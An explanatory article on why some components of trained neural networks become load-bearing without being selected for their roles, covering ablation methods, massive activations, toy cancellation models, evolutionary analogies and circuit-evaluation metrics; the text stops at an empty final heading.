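# How unselected components of neural networks become necessary to them

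## What is a load-bearing component in a neural network?

A load-bearing component of a neural network is a part whose removal after training clearly worsens the network's performance. It may be as small as a single number or as large as a whole layer. Training scores a network only on its outputs, so no engineer decides beforehand which internal parts will matter. Researchers find out afterwards by disabling parts and measuring how much performance drops. Some of the parts that matter most look like accidents. In several large language models, a handful of internal values are thousands of times larger than their neighbours and stay nearly constant regardless of the input text, but performance collapses when researchers set them to zero.

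To explain such a dependence, we need to know both what the part does in the finished network and how it came to be there. The two are easy to confuse because the usual experiments examine only the finished network.

### How a language model completes a sentence

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

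A competent language model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after the words "The key to the cabinet", and a lower one after "The keys to the cabinet". Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used sentence pairs of this kind in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* to study Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published saved copies from all stages of training. To favour the right verb, parts of the network must register whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the last word, and raise the probability of the matching verb there.

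Pythia models are transformers, like most current language models. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token position, the residual stream; in the model pythia-1b each list has 2,048 entries. The list begins as a fixed code for the token. Each of the 16 layers then adds to it in two ways. Attention heads, eight per layer in pythia-1b, move information between positions: a head scores the current position against itself and every earlier one, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up information from those positions in those proportions. A feed-forward block of 8,192 neurons works on each position separately. In symbols, with h(0) for the initial code,

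h(after layer n) = h(0) + everything that heads and feed-forward blocks in layers 1 to n have added.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the list at the last position into a score for every token, and these scores determine the probabilities. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes that parts in different layers affect one another only through the residual stream. A later part therefore always receives a sum, and during training it develops on sums that already contain whatever the earlier parts add, useful or not.

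The weights start out random. Training runs the network on real text and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For language models, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69 nats; at one tenth, it is 2.30. Gradient descent, the training procedure, computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Pythia's training took 143,000 such steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one of these steps. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, including the starting weights, so runs with different seeds produce different networks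 of the same design.

Researchers can use checkpoints to see when a model gains an ability. Yao and colleagues found that at step 512 their models still preferred the singular verb, whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, pythia-1b got 99% of the sentence pairs right.

### Ablation and the size of a load

To ablate a component is to disable it while the rest of the network runs as before. Later parts still need some number as input, so the experimenter has to supply a substitute. Zero ablation puts in zero. Mean ablation puts in the component's average over some reference text, which removes whatever the component conveys about the particular sentence and leaves its usual level in place. (Other substitutes exist, such as the component's value on a different sentence.) The load on a component C is then a difference of two losses:

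load(C) = loss with C ablated − loss of the intact network.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives a more general version that allows other measures of performance. It also requires the rest of the model to stay fixed when the value of C changes.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Massive activations are oversized, nearly constant values in the residual stream. LLaMA2-13B, an open model from Meta, has two of them, on the first token. Setting them to zero at the layer where they first appear raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on a set of Wikipedia articles from 4.88 to 5,729, a load of about 7.1 nats. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, zeroing four massive activations raised perplexity to infinity and cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%,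 roughly the level of guessing. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm.

Sun and colleagues then set the massive activations to their average instead, and perplexity on the same articles stayed at 5.47 in the smaller model and 4.88 in the larger. So the load is enormous or nil, depending on what replaces the activations. Setting them to zero removes a value the network needs, while setting them to their average removes only the value's slight variation from text to text, which the network doesn't need.

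The gap between substitutes is usually less dramatic than that, but it is rarely small. On sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model GPT-2 small completes with "John", Li and Janson searched for the constant that did the least damage when it replaced a component's output. For the median head or feed-forward block, this minimum was 11% of the damage under zero ablation and 33% of the damage under mean ablation. Much of the damage measured under zero or mean ablation is therefore caused by the substitute. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zero ablation is harsher because, even when the ablated part is irrelevant to the task, suddenly removing its output from the shared stream can give relevant parts in later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.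 Mean ablation carries the same risk to a lesser degree, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns about both.

A component's load also depends on the data used to test it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes neurons that are active only in one kind of text, such as French or code in the Go programming language. Fixing such a neuron at zero raised the loss on that kind of text and barely affected the loss on other text. Doing this to one French neuron raised the loss on French by 8% in a model with 70 million weights and by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. Testing either model on English alone would have made the neuron seem unimportant. Mean ablation also requires choosing which data to average over. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) replaced the activation of a neuron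 that responds to German with its average over English text. The average over German text would have preserved most of the neuron's usual signal.

There is no agreed threshold for "clearly worse", so comparison groups help. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, studied features, which are directions in a model's activations that a second network extracts, each active on a limited set of tokens. In a Pythia model with a final loss of about 2.9 nats, disabling 51 features that had stayed stable through most of training raised the loss by 0.90 nats. Disabling 49 less stable features of similar standing raised it by 0.57, and disabling 52 features from the lowest tier, chosen to be active about as often, had no measurable effect. Both of the first two groups are load-bearing, but the evidence that stable features bear more load is weaker,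 since the error ranges of 0.90 and 0.57 overlap. In a larger Pythia model, the difference was clearer, with an increase of 0.52 nats for the stable features and 0.14 for the less stable ones, but disabling the lowest tier raised the loss by 0.24, more than disabling the less stable group.

### What "not selected" can mean

Every part of every network is "not selected" in the weakest sense of the phrase. The loss is computed from the network's output and the correct answer, and no term in it refers to a particular neuron or head. Two networks with identical outputs have identical losses, even if their internals are quite different. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, does not single out any part either.

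A part is a by-product if the architecture, the optimizer or chance produced it, and it did not arise because its present role lowered the loss. Some features begin by chance. Stecher and colleagues found that about a third of their stable features were already weakly active before training began, when all weights were random. Many by-products never come to matter. Quirke and colleagues counted 229 neurons in a small Pythia model that accurately distinguished German from English at some point in training. Most had no noticeable effect on the loss when ablated, and most of the early ones soon stopped making the distinction. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the researcher Naomi Saphra cites image classifiers in which single neurons respond strongly to one class, such as cats. Networks performed better when experimenters kept these neurons from forming, even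 though the neurons look essential.

A part may also have been useful from the beginning, but for something else. One of the German neurons is a well-documented case. By checkpoint 13 it already separated the two languages well, and it was useful partly because it directly raised the probability of common German tokens. The model could by then also complete many frequent three-token German sequences without the neuron. Ablating the neuron raised the loss on German text by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by over 10% at checkpoint 100, because neurons in later layers that complete those sequences had come to respond only when the German neuron was also active. In the finished model, removing it more than doubled the loss on the sequences that Quirke and colleagues examined, but they had picked sequences for which the neuron matters, so the doubling does not describe German text in general. Oddly,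 the model's predictions of these sequences barely improved while the dependence grew. Quirke and colleagues guess that the dependence keeps the sequence neurons from responding by mistake to other text.

Training still shapes a component that began as a by-product, because gradient descent adjusts every weight that affects the loss. If ablating a component badly damages the network, small changes to its weights will almost always have affected the loss at some stage of training, and gradient descent will have tuned them. A load-bearing by-product has therefore usually been under selection for a long time by the end of training. Calling a component "unselected" is a claim about why it first appeared, which ablating the finished network cannot establish.

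Evidence about a component's origins has to come from training itself. Saphra argued this in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), using a comparison to evolutionary biology and an example from her own work. She and her coauthors had trained text classifiers with many seeds and found that the resulting models fell into clusters that generalized differently. They suspected that runs had become trapped in different regions, but one cluster might have contained slower runs on their way to the other. They needed checkpoints to tell these explanations apart. The checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, although some others did cross over. Checkpoints show the order of events, but Saphra grants that causal claims also need interventions. To show that a part arose for a given reason, researchers have to change the training and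 see whether it still arises.

### Needed to run and needed to learn

A component is necessary for running a network if the trained network fails without it, and necessary for learning if training would not have reached that network without it. The massive activations in LLaMA2 are necessary for running it, as the zeroing experiment shows. They do not appear to be necessary for learning, since when Sun and colleagues gave the attention heads explicit constant terms, they could train models that never developed massive activations.

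Positional embeddings are nearly the reverse case, because they help a model learn but can be removed late in training. Designers add them to a transformer to signal word order, commonly by rotating the vectors that a head compares so that the score depends on the distance between two tokens. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) compares a model trained with them for 16,000 steps, one trained without them for 16,000 steps, and one trained with them for 14,000 steps and without them for the last 2,000. The third model matched the first and beat the second. Token codes are nearly alike early in training, so without a position signal each head spreads its attention almost evenly over all earlier tokens, and the gradients that would make it less even are tiny. The embeddings make attention uneven from the start.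 The model without them still learned, but more slowly, so they were needed only to learn this well within 16,000 steps.

Those last 2,000 steps gave the other weights time to adjust. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, tested removal without any adjustment, in a tiny network that had to recall stored pairs of tokens. Adding a mathematical step to how the network read its memory raised the number of successful runs from 3 in 16 to 9 in 16. Seven of the nine successful networks still solved the task after the step was removed, though they lost 5 to 9 points of accuracy. Adding the step to twelve networks stuck at chance did not get any of them to solve the task. Here too "needed" is a little strong, because the plain network succeeded in 11 of 16 runs when the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, decayed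 more slowly.

Whether a network needs a component to run can depend on whether the rest of the network is allowed to adjust. LayerNorm is an operation that rescales the residual stream before each block uses it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the rescaling in GPT-2 with division by a fixed average, in effect a mean ablation. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model beyond repair. When they did it one place at a time, with a little further training after each removal, the largest GPT-2 ended up only 0.025 nats worse on its usual kind of text than a copy that kept LayerNorm and had the same extra training. LayerNorm therefore bears a large load by the definition of load, which holds everything else fixed, but a very similar network can work almost as well without it. On a broader collection of text, the altered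 model's average loss was 130 nats, against 2.4 for the original, but a very small number of sequences accounted for the difference, and the two models were nearly equal on the median token.

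## How can a part that was never selected for its role become necessary?

GPT-2 can work without LayerNorm once its other weights have had time to adjust. The same kind of adjustment can make a part necessary even if it did nothing useful when it first appeared. This happens when other parts change in ways that work only while it is present. Removing it then harms the network, even if the network would have done just as well had the part never existed.

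In old software, a part can become necessary because other parts have come to depend on it. A programmer attaches part B to part A because A is a convenient place for it. When A later needs a change, the change might break B, so the programmer leaves A alone and adds part C to work around both. The result is informally called a spaghetti tower, a structure in which many parts support others without anyone having intended them to.

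### Assets and spare parts in evolution

In *Genetic Variability, Twin Hybrids and Constant Hybrids* (1918), the geneticist Hermann Muller described how this happens in living things. A new trait survives because it helps the organism as it already is. Other necessary traits later change in ways that make them depend on it, which makes it necessary too. Muller concluded that losing such a trait, or even changing it slightly, would probably be fatal.

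Talk.Origins Archive's *Irreducible Complexity as an Evolutionary Prediction* (2006) illustrates the idea with a simplified history of blood clotting. At first, a single enzyme responds to damaged tissue by activating the protein that forms clots. The enzyme's gene then duplicates by chance, producing two copies, A and B, one of which is redundant. A mutates so that it also activates B, which speeds up clotting. Because A now activates B, B can lose its own response to damaged tissue, after which clotting requires both.

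Muller's parts are useful from the start, as the German neuron in Pythia was. The biologist Arlin Stoltzfus dropped that condition in *On the possibility of constructive neutral evolution* (1999). In his account, a part can begin as excess capacity, meaning that it could do something the organism does not yet need and could be lost without harm. A change elsewhere, harmless while the part is present, then makes the organism depend on the part. "Neutral" here means that a change affects survival and reproduction so little that chance, rather than natural selection, determines whether it spreads.

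His most detailed example comes from trypanosomes, a group of single-celled organisms. Many of their mitochondrial genes lack some letters of the finished genetic message, and short molecules called guide RNAs direct the insertion of those letters into the RNA copy. A guide comes from a duplicated stretch of the gene itself, so it can supply a missing letter only if the duplication happened before the gene lost that letter. At first the guide has nothing to correct. But while the guide is present, a deletion that would otherwise ruin the gene does no damage and may spread by chance. After that, the gene no longer works without the guide.

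Reversing the first deletion is possible but unlikely. It requires inserting one letter at one exact place, whereas a guide that covers n sites allows a second deletion at any of the other n − 1. Deletions are also r times as frequent as insertions. A second edited site is therefore r(n − 1) times as likely as a return to no edited sites. With r = 10 and n = 20, both within the ranges Stoltzfus considered, the ratio is 190.

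Stoltzfus applied similar reasoning to duplicated genes. Mutations that weaken a gene are more common than mutations that strengthen it, and an organism with two copies can tolerate some weakening of either. Eventually both copies may be so weak that the organism needs both. In his simulations with a colleague, roughly 10 to 30% of redundant pairs became permanent this way within a few million generations.

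How often this happens is less clear. Stoltzfus grants that some of his starting conditions are assumptions, and in a later review, *Constructive neutral evolution* (2012), he leaves open whether the process is common. Some experimental support comes from Finnigan and colleagues, who demonstrated a similar history for a ring of proteins in fungi (cited in *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis*).

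The order of events matters for the comparison with neural networks. In *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021) imagine a clock that gains an extra gear with its own power source. The extra gear makes no difference at first, but once the central gear loses power, the clock needs the extra one to run. They distinguish this from cases where the harmful change comes first and selection then favours something that compensates for it.

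In evolutionary biology, a spandrel is a trait that exists as a side effect of something else; the human chin is a proposed example. Exaptation is the process by which a trait acquires a use it did not evolve for. A spandrel can become necessary through exaptation, or because other parts have adjusted to it, even if it never acquires a use.

### A chip with disconnected working parts

Selection on outputs alone can produce odd dependencies in hardware too. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure 100 logic cells on a real chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock. Each generation contained 50 candidate configurations of 1,800 bits, scored only on their output voltage. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit held a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage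 for the other.

Thompson then searched for the largest set of cells that he could fix at constant values without changing the behaviour, which amounts to ablating them. The circuit used only 32 cells, several of which had no path of connections to the output. Fixing any one of the disconnected cells in the top-left corner had a small effect, such as stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing another disconnected cell severely degraded the circuit, although none of its neighbours took its result as an input. Thompson suspected that such cells acted on nearby ones through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. He also found cells whose individual effects were too small for his automatic test to detect but whose combined effect was noticeable.

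When he moved the circuit that had performed best to a different area of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

The chip is good evidence that a system scored on outputs can come to rely on physical side effects that an engineer would have ruled out. It is weaker evidence about how that reliance developed, because Thompson did not trace when the disconnected cells began to matter. They may have improved the score from the moment they had any influence.

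### Two numbers that cancel

A model with two numbers is enough to follow the whole history. Let a be what an early component adds to the residual stream and b what a later component adds. The correct total is zero, so the network needs neither. The loss is

L = ½(a + b)².

Suppose that chance sets a = 5 and b = 0 before training. The slope of the loss is the same for both numbers:

∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂b = a + b.

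With equal learning rates, gradient descent therefore always subtracts the same amount from a and b, so the difference a − b stays at 5. The sum a + b shrinks as 5e^(−2t), where t is training time (for small steps, the learning rate times the number of steps). Training ends at a = 2.5, b = −2.5, the only point where the sum is 0 and the difference is 5.

| Time | a | b | Loss | Loss with a set to zero | Load on a |
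|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | −12.5 |
| 0.55 | 3.33 | −1.67 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| End | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 3.125 | 3.125 |

At the start, deleting a would have solved the task. By the end, deleting it raises the loss from 0 to 3.125, because b still subtracts 2.5 when there is nothing to cancel. Deleting b alone raises the loss by the same amount. Replacing a with its average changes nothing, since a is the same for every input, much as the massive activations in LLaMA2 are nearly the same for every text. An experimenter who zeroed only a would conclude that the network needs it, while one who replaced it with its average would conclude that the network doesn't. Deleting both a and b leaves the loss at 0, and only this test shows that the pair accomplishes nothing.

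The load depends on how quickly each number can change. If a learned nine times as fast as b, training would end at a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, with a load of 0.125. If a could not change at all, b would have to reach −5, and the load would be 12.5. So a network comes to depend most on a part that changes slowly compared with the parts that adjust to it.

Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues distinguish compensation after harm from constructive neutral evolution, and this history is an example of the first. The number a initially causes an error, and b changes because doing so lowers the loss. Training selected b for cancelling a, but it never selected a for anything and only made it smaller.

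### What weight decay removes and what it creates

Weight decay pulls both numbers towards zero. With strength λ, the equations of motion become

da/dt = −(a + b) − λa,  db/dt = −(a + b) − λb.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d(a − b)/dt = −λ(a − b), so the difference now shrinks as 5e^(−λt) instead of staying constant. With λ = 0.01, it halves about every 69 time units (ln 2 / 0.01), or about 69,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. The error a + b halves every 0.34 time units, about 200 times faster, so the loss can appear to have converged long before the useless dependency has gone.

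The same law holds in larger networks under certain conditions. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives that when adding the same amount to every weight in a group leaves the loss unchanged, the sum of those weights decays exponentially at a rate proportional to the weight decay. Flipping the sign of b turns the toy model into exactly this case. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) considers a wider range of directions in which the weights can move without changing a network's predictions on its training data, and concludes that only weight decay pulls the weights back along them.

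Weight decay can also create a dependency. Suppose the correct total is 5 instead of 0, so that the loss is ½(a + b − 5)², and training starts again from a = 5, b = 0. At first a supplies the whole total, and removing b does not change the loss. Weight decay shrinks the difference between a and b as before, until each supplies about 2.5 and removing either one raises the loss by about 3.2. The intact model's loss stays close to zero throughout, so b becomes necessary without any noticeable gain in performance. This makes the example closer to Stoltzfus's duplicated genes, although weight decay pushes steadily in one direction, whereas the change in his genes also depends on chance.

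### Could gradient descent rebuild the base?

One objection to the comparison with evolution is that gradient descent changes every weight at every step, while evolution mostly works through separate mutations, each of which has to survive in the organism as it is. Gradient descent could therefore dismantle the useless pair by shrinking a and b together. More generally, it could revise an early structure along with everything that depends on it.

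The toy model partly supports this, since gradient descent did halve a. It would have reduced a further if more parts had depended on it. Suppose nine later parts each have to cancel a separately, so the loss is the sum of nine terms, ½(a + b₁)² to ½(a + b₉)². All nine errors push a downwards, and training ends with a at 0.5 instead of 2.5. Gradient descent strongly corrects an early part that causes errors in many later parts.

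But the correction stops once the errors are gone. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, which is zero for both numbers once a + b = 0. Lowering a by 1 and raising b by 1 would keep the loss at zero, so gradient descent doesn't make that change. Training stops at the first point it reaches on the line a + b = 0, where all points are equally good. In this model, being able to change all the weights at once makes no difference after the parts have adjusted.

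Gradient descent can fail to make a joint change even when that change would lower the loss. Take L = ½(1 − xy)² at x = y = 0. Changing either number alone leaves the loss at ½, while setting both to 1 brings it to zero. Both slopes are zero at the starting point, so gradient descent stays there. Almost any small random push would get it moving, because some nearby points have lower loss. On the line a + b = 0, a push along the line does not help, because the new point is just as flat as the old one.

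The toy model is a special case because both numbers always change by the same amount, so steps of any size preserve a − b. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) points out that gradient descent with finite steps does not in general follow the conservation laws of idealized, continuous training, and studies which of those laws fail when training oscillates. In real training, quantities like a − b can therefore drift even without weight decay, but this drift does not necessarily shrink the dependency.

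The comparison with evolution also has a gap. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* argues that such dependencies are nearly irreversible because a system has more ways to become more complex than to return to its earlier state, and because systems tolerate added parts better than missing ones. Nothing in the toy model corresponds to this. Weight decay moves the toy model along a smooth path from a = 2.5, b = −2.5 back to zero without raising the loss. The gradual removal of LayerNorm from GPT-2 suggests that large networks sometimes also have paths that barely raise the loss, though people had to force the network along that one.

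### Obsolete heads and cancelled noise

Naomi Saphra raises the possibility of such leftovers in language models in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. Her example is BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words. Some of its attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object, and other researchers had found that removing these heads hurts the model more than removing others. Saphra asks whether the heads might be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having formed early and become obsolete as the model developed a more complex representation that does not rely on them. Removing them could still do damage if they had by then become entangled with the rest of the model, as parts of subnetworks that generate and cancel noise. The damage therefore might not mean that BERT uses these heads to process grammar.

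In the toy model's terms, a is the noise from the obsolete head and b is the learned cancellation. Saphra offers the idea as a "what if", and her experiments do not test it. They show that BERT's grammatical abilities stay poor if training prevents the specialized heads from forming. This suggests that the model needs those heads to learn grammar, but they could still be obsolete by the end of training. Saphra gives a reason to expect some obsolete parts in her essay in The Gradient. Early in training, language models behave much like tables of common word sequences, and they learn more complex linguistic patterns later.

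Training can leave traces of what it suppresses. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a classifier that read a network's hidden activations could detect a feature with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After further training had suppressed the feature, the score was still about 0.72, although simpler linear classifiers did no better than chance. Adding a modest amount of noise to the activations reduced the 0.72 to chance too. A faint trace of the feature therefore remained, but being able to detect it does not mean that the network depended on it.

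Saphra's hypothesis also requires the cancelling parts to keep cancelling after the head is removed. The toy model assumes this, because a and b are fixed numbers that don't depend on the input or on each other. It also leaves out nonlinear functions, optimizers that give each weight its own step size, and the possibility that a becomes useful during training, in which case deleting both parts would do harm. The most serious omission here is that b can't respond to a, since a later part of a transformer can take an earlier part's output as input. If b is computed as −a each time, setting a to zero also sets b to zero, and the removal is harmless.

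In at least one real model, cancellation is mostly a response to the output being cancelled. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines a four-layer language model in which six of the eight attention heads in the third layer together erase 90.7% of what one head in the first layer writes to the residual stream. When the experimenters kept those six heads from reading the first-layer head's output, about 85% of the third layer's erasure disappeared. Ablating the first-layer head should therefore also remove most of the erasure and leave little uncancelled noise.

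## How do researchers test whether a component is needed?

Ablating one head in that four-layer model also changes the outputs of six later heads, because they use its output. Like this ablation, most tests of a component replace one value, leave the weights unchanged, and let the later layers recompute from the altered residual stream. The tests differ in the replacement value and in how far they let the change spread, so they measure different things.

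| Method | What replaces the component's output | What stays in place | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Nothing of the component | Does the network need this output at all? |
| Mean ablation | Its average over reference text | Its usual level | Does the network need the output to vary with the input? |
| Resample ablation | Its value on a random other input | Its usual level and spread | Does the network need the output to match this input? |
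| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | The most helpful fixed level | How well could the other parts do without information from this one? |
| Activation patching | Its value on a closely matched input | Everything the two inputs share | Does the component carry the difference between the inputs? |
| Path patching | The same, along one route only | All other routes | Through which later parts does the component act? |
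| Gradient attribution | Nothing (a formula estimates the effect) | The whole network | Which components are worth patching? |

### Choosing a substitute

Resample ablation can introduce wrong information as well as remove information. Suppose that in "The key to the cabinet", a head carries to the last word the information that the subject is singular. If the substitute comes from a sentence with a plural subject, the later layers receive the information that the subject is plural.

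Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is harm from the substitute value itself, which may make the network respond as if it had received a different input, or may conflict with the other components' outputs and so produce activations unlike any in training. Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete all of the component's information about the input, because none of their substitutes depends on the current input. Any difference in damage between them therefore comes from spoofing.

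Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing by using gradient descent to search for the constant that does the least damage. No other substitute that ignores the input can do less damage on average. Resample ablation, for instance, does the average damage of many fixed values, which can't be less than the damage done by the best of them. On the sentences about Mary and John, optimal ablation did 18% as much damage as resample ablation for the median component.

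Optimal ablation can miss a network's dependence on by-products, though. It finds little or no dependence on the cancelling numbers in the toy model or the massive activations in LLaMA2, because their usual values are constants that can replace them without harm. Optimal ablation measures how much the network needs a component's information. To test whether the network needs the component's constant level, an experimenter has to set the component to zero or some other value far from the usual one.

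### Patching a component or a path

Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in one respect. The experimenter runs the network on "The keys to the cabinet", stores a component's output, and inserts it while the network processes "The key to the cabinet". If the network's preference shifts from "is" towards "are", the component carries information about the subject's number. The sentences have the same length and structure, so the test can't detect components that handle only length or structure. Such pairs are easy to write for verb agreement, but Li and Janson note that they may be impossible to write for more general behaviours.

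Patching a component's output changes the input to every later component that reads it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) describe narrower versions in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. In edge patching, one later component receives the patched output and the others receive the original. In path patching, the change passes along one chain of components. The number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing all of them is often impractical.

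Yao and colleagues used a related method to find which head passes on a given neuron's signal. They changed the neuron's activation and measured the effect, then changed it again while holding the head's corresponding input at its original value. They attributed the part of the effect that disappeared to the route through that head.

### Gradient attribution as a first filter

Patching requires a separate run of the network for each component. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and feed-forward blocks, and as many as 350,208 feed-forward neurons. Gradient attribution estimates the effect of patching all of them at once:

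estimated effect = (value on the altered input − value on the original input) × slope,

where the slope is the rate at which the model's score, such as the log-probability of the right answer, changes with the component's value.

The formula assumes that the slope is constant between the two values, but in the toy model it changes. At the end of training, where a = 2.5 and b = −2.5, the slope of the loss ½(a + b)² is zero, so the estimated effect of changing a from 2.5 to 0 is −2.5 × 0 = 0. The true effect is 3.125. A refinement called integrated gradients uses the average slope between the two values. Here that average is −1.25, and −2.5 × −1.25 gives the correct 3.125. Li and Subramani approximate this average with five points between the two inputs.

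They also tried relevance patching, which treats parts of the network's nonlinear functions as constants when it computes the slope. They used both methods to find circuits, sets of connected components that together carry out one task. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical), while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Attribution scores are therefore weak evidence by themselves. Yao and colleagues use relevance patching only to propose neurons, which they then test by intervening.

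### Formulas for necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues measure verb agreement by the agreement gap G, an average difference in log-probability between two verbs. Let b be a sentence such as "The key to the cabinet" and s its partner, "The keys to the cabinet". Then

G(b) = average of ln [p(is | b) / p(are | b)]

G(s) = average of ln [p(is | s) / p(are | s)].

In a model that has learned agreement, G(b) is positive and G(s) negative. For a component C,

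necessity(C) = [G(b) − G(b with C at its average)] / G(b)

sufficiency(C) = [G(b) − G(b with C's value from s)] / [G(b) − G(s)].

Researchers measure necessity as the share of the gap that mean ablation removes. They measure sufficiency by comparing the effect of patching C with the effect of changing the subject itself.

Suppose G(b) = 3, which makes "is" about 20 times as probable as "are", and G(s) = −3. If setting a head's output to its average lowers the gap on b from 3 to 1.2, the head's necessity is (3 − 1.2)/3 = 60%. If replacing its output on b with its output on s lowers the gap from 3 to −1.5, its sufficiency is (3 + 1.5)/(3 + 3) = 75%.

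The two measures would be equal if the head's contribution added to the gap and its average lay halfway between its singular and plural values. The swap would then move the gap twice as far as averaging did, to −0.6, and both measures would be 60%. If they differ, at least one of these conditions is false.

### Faithfulness and completeness of a circuit

For whole circuits, researchers often use two related measures. Faithfulness is how well the circuit performs when everything outside it is ablated. Completeness is how much performance survives when the circuit itself is ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation for both. If m(X) is the average score when only the parts in X run normally, then

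faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

completeness(C) = [m(everything except C) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)].

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, confusingly, 0 on completeness. Suppose a network contains two separate circuits that can each do the task alone. Each scores 1 on faithfulness but also 1 on completeness, because the other still works when it is removed. A researcher who measured only faithfulness could find one circuit and miss the other.

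Yao and colleagues prefer sufficiency to faithfulness because it is hard to decide what counts as "everything outside the circuit" for a single neuron or head.

### Sufficient but not necessary

A component can be sufficient to change an answer without being necessary to keep it. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves that this can happen even when components' contributions simply add together. In the simplest case, two components' contributions sum to a score whose sign decides between answers A and B. On an input where A is correct, each component contributes 1, for a total of 2. On an input where B is correct, each contributes −0.5, for a total of −1.

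Patching one component's value from the first input into the run on the second changes the score to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the answer to A. Setting the same component to zero instead only raises the score to −0.5, so the answer stays B. Patching moves the score by the difference between the component's two values (here 1.5), and zero ablation moves it by the size of the component's value on the current input (here 0.5), so either effect can be large when the other is small.

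Khemais found a similar difference between the results of patching and ablation in a small trained transformer. Patching the output of the first feed-forward block flipped the answer on 85% of test pairs, but the model still got 57% of the answers right after the weights behind that output were ablated.

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) reports such a split in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the relation between two words from the model's residual stream. Hypernymy links a word to a more general one (dog to animal), and hyponymy links it to a more specific one (dog to beagle). For each relation, they selected the 256 features that mattered most to the classifier. Injecting these features into unrelated word pairs raised the share of pairs classified as having the relation by 69 percentage points for hypernymy and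 75 for hyponymy. Setting the features to zero in pairs that did have the relation changed the classifier's answer from right to wrong in 35% of cases for hypernymy and 41% for hyponymy.

The two relations look much alike on those numbers, but ablation lowered the classifier's margin over the next-best relation by 0.18 standardized units for hypernymy and 0.94 for hyponymy. Injection raised the margin by about 3 units for both. Diera and Scherp conclude that the model encodes hypernymy redundantly across many features and hyponymy in a compact set. The margins fit that reading, but they come from the added classifier, and the experiment did not test whether the model's own predictions depend on these features.

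### When the substitute does the damage

When an experimenter ablates a component to show that the network needs it, spoofing makes the component look more necessary than it is, because the substitute causes damage of its own. The same kind of damage makes a circuit look worse than it is when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit to show that the circuit is enough.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation partly by arguing that implausible activations should hurt performance much more often than they help, so they are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. In early experiments, activation patching made good scores easier to reach, but the resulting circuits were less satisfactory. Mean ablation gave much more complete circuits.

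Li and Janson's results suggest how much the choice of replacement values can affect circuits. For the Mary and John sentences, they searched for the best circuits with 1,000 connections. When optimal constants replaced everything outside the circuit, the remaining error was 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with resampled values. Some of that improvement may come from the constants rather than the circuit, because constants fitted to one task can supply whatever all its examples have in common, such as the fact that the next word is a name.

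### Scores that change with the method

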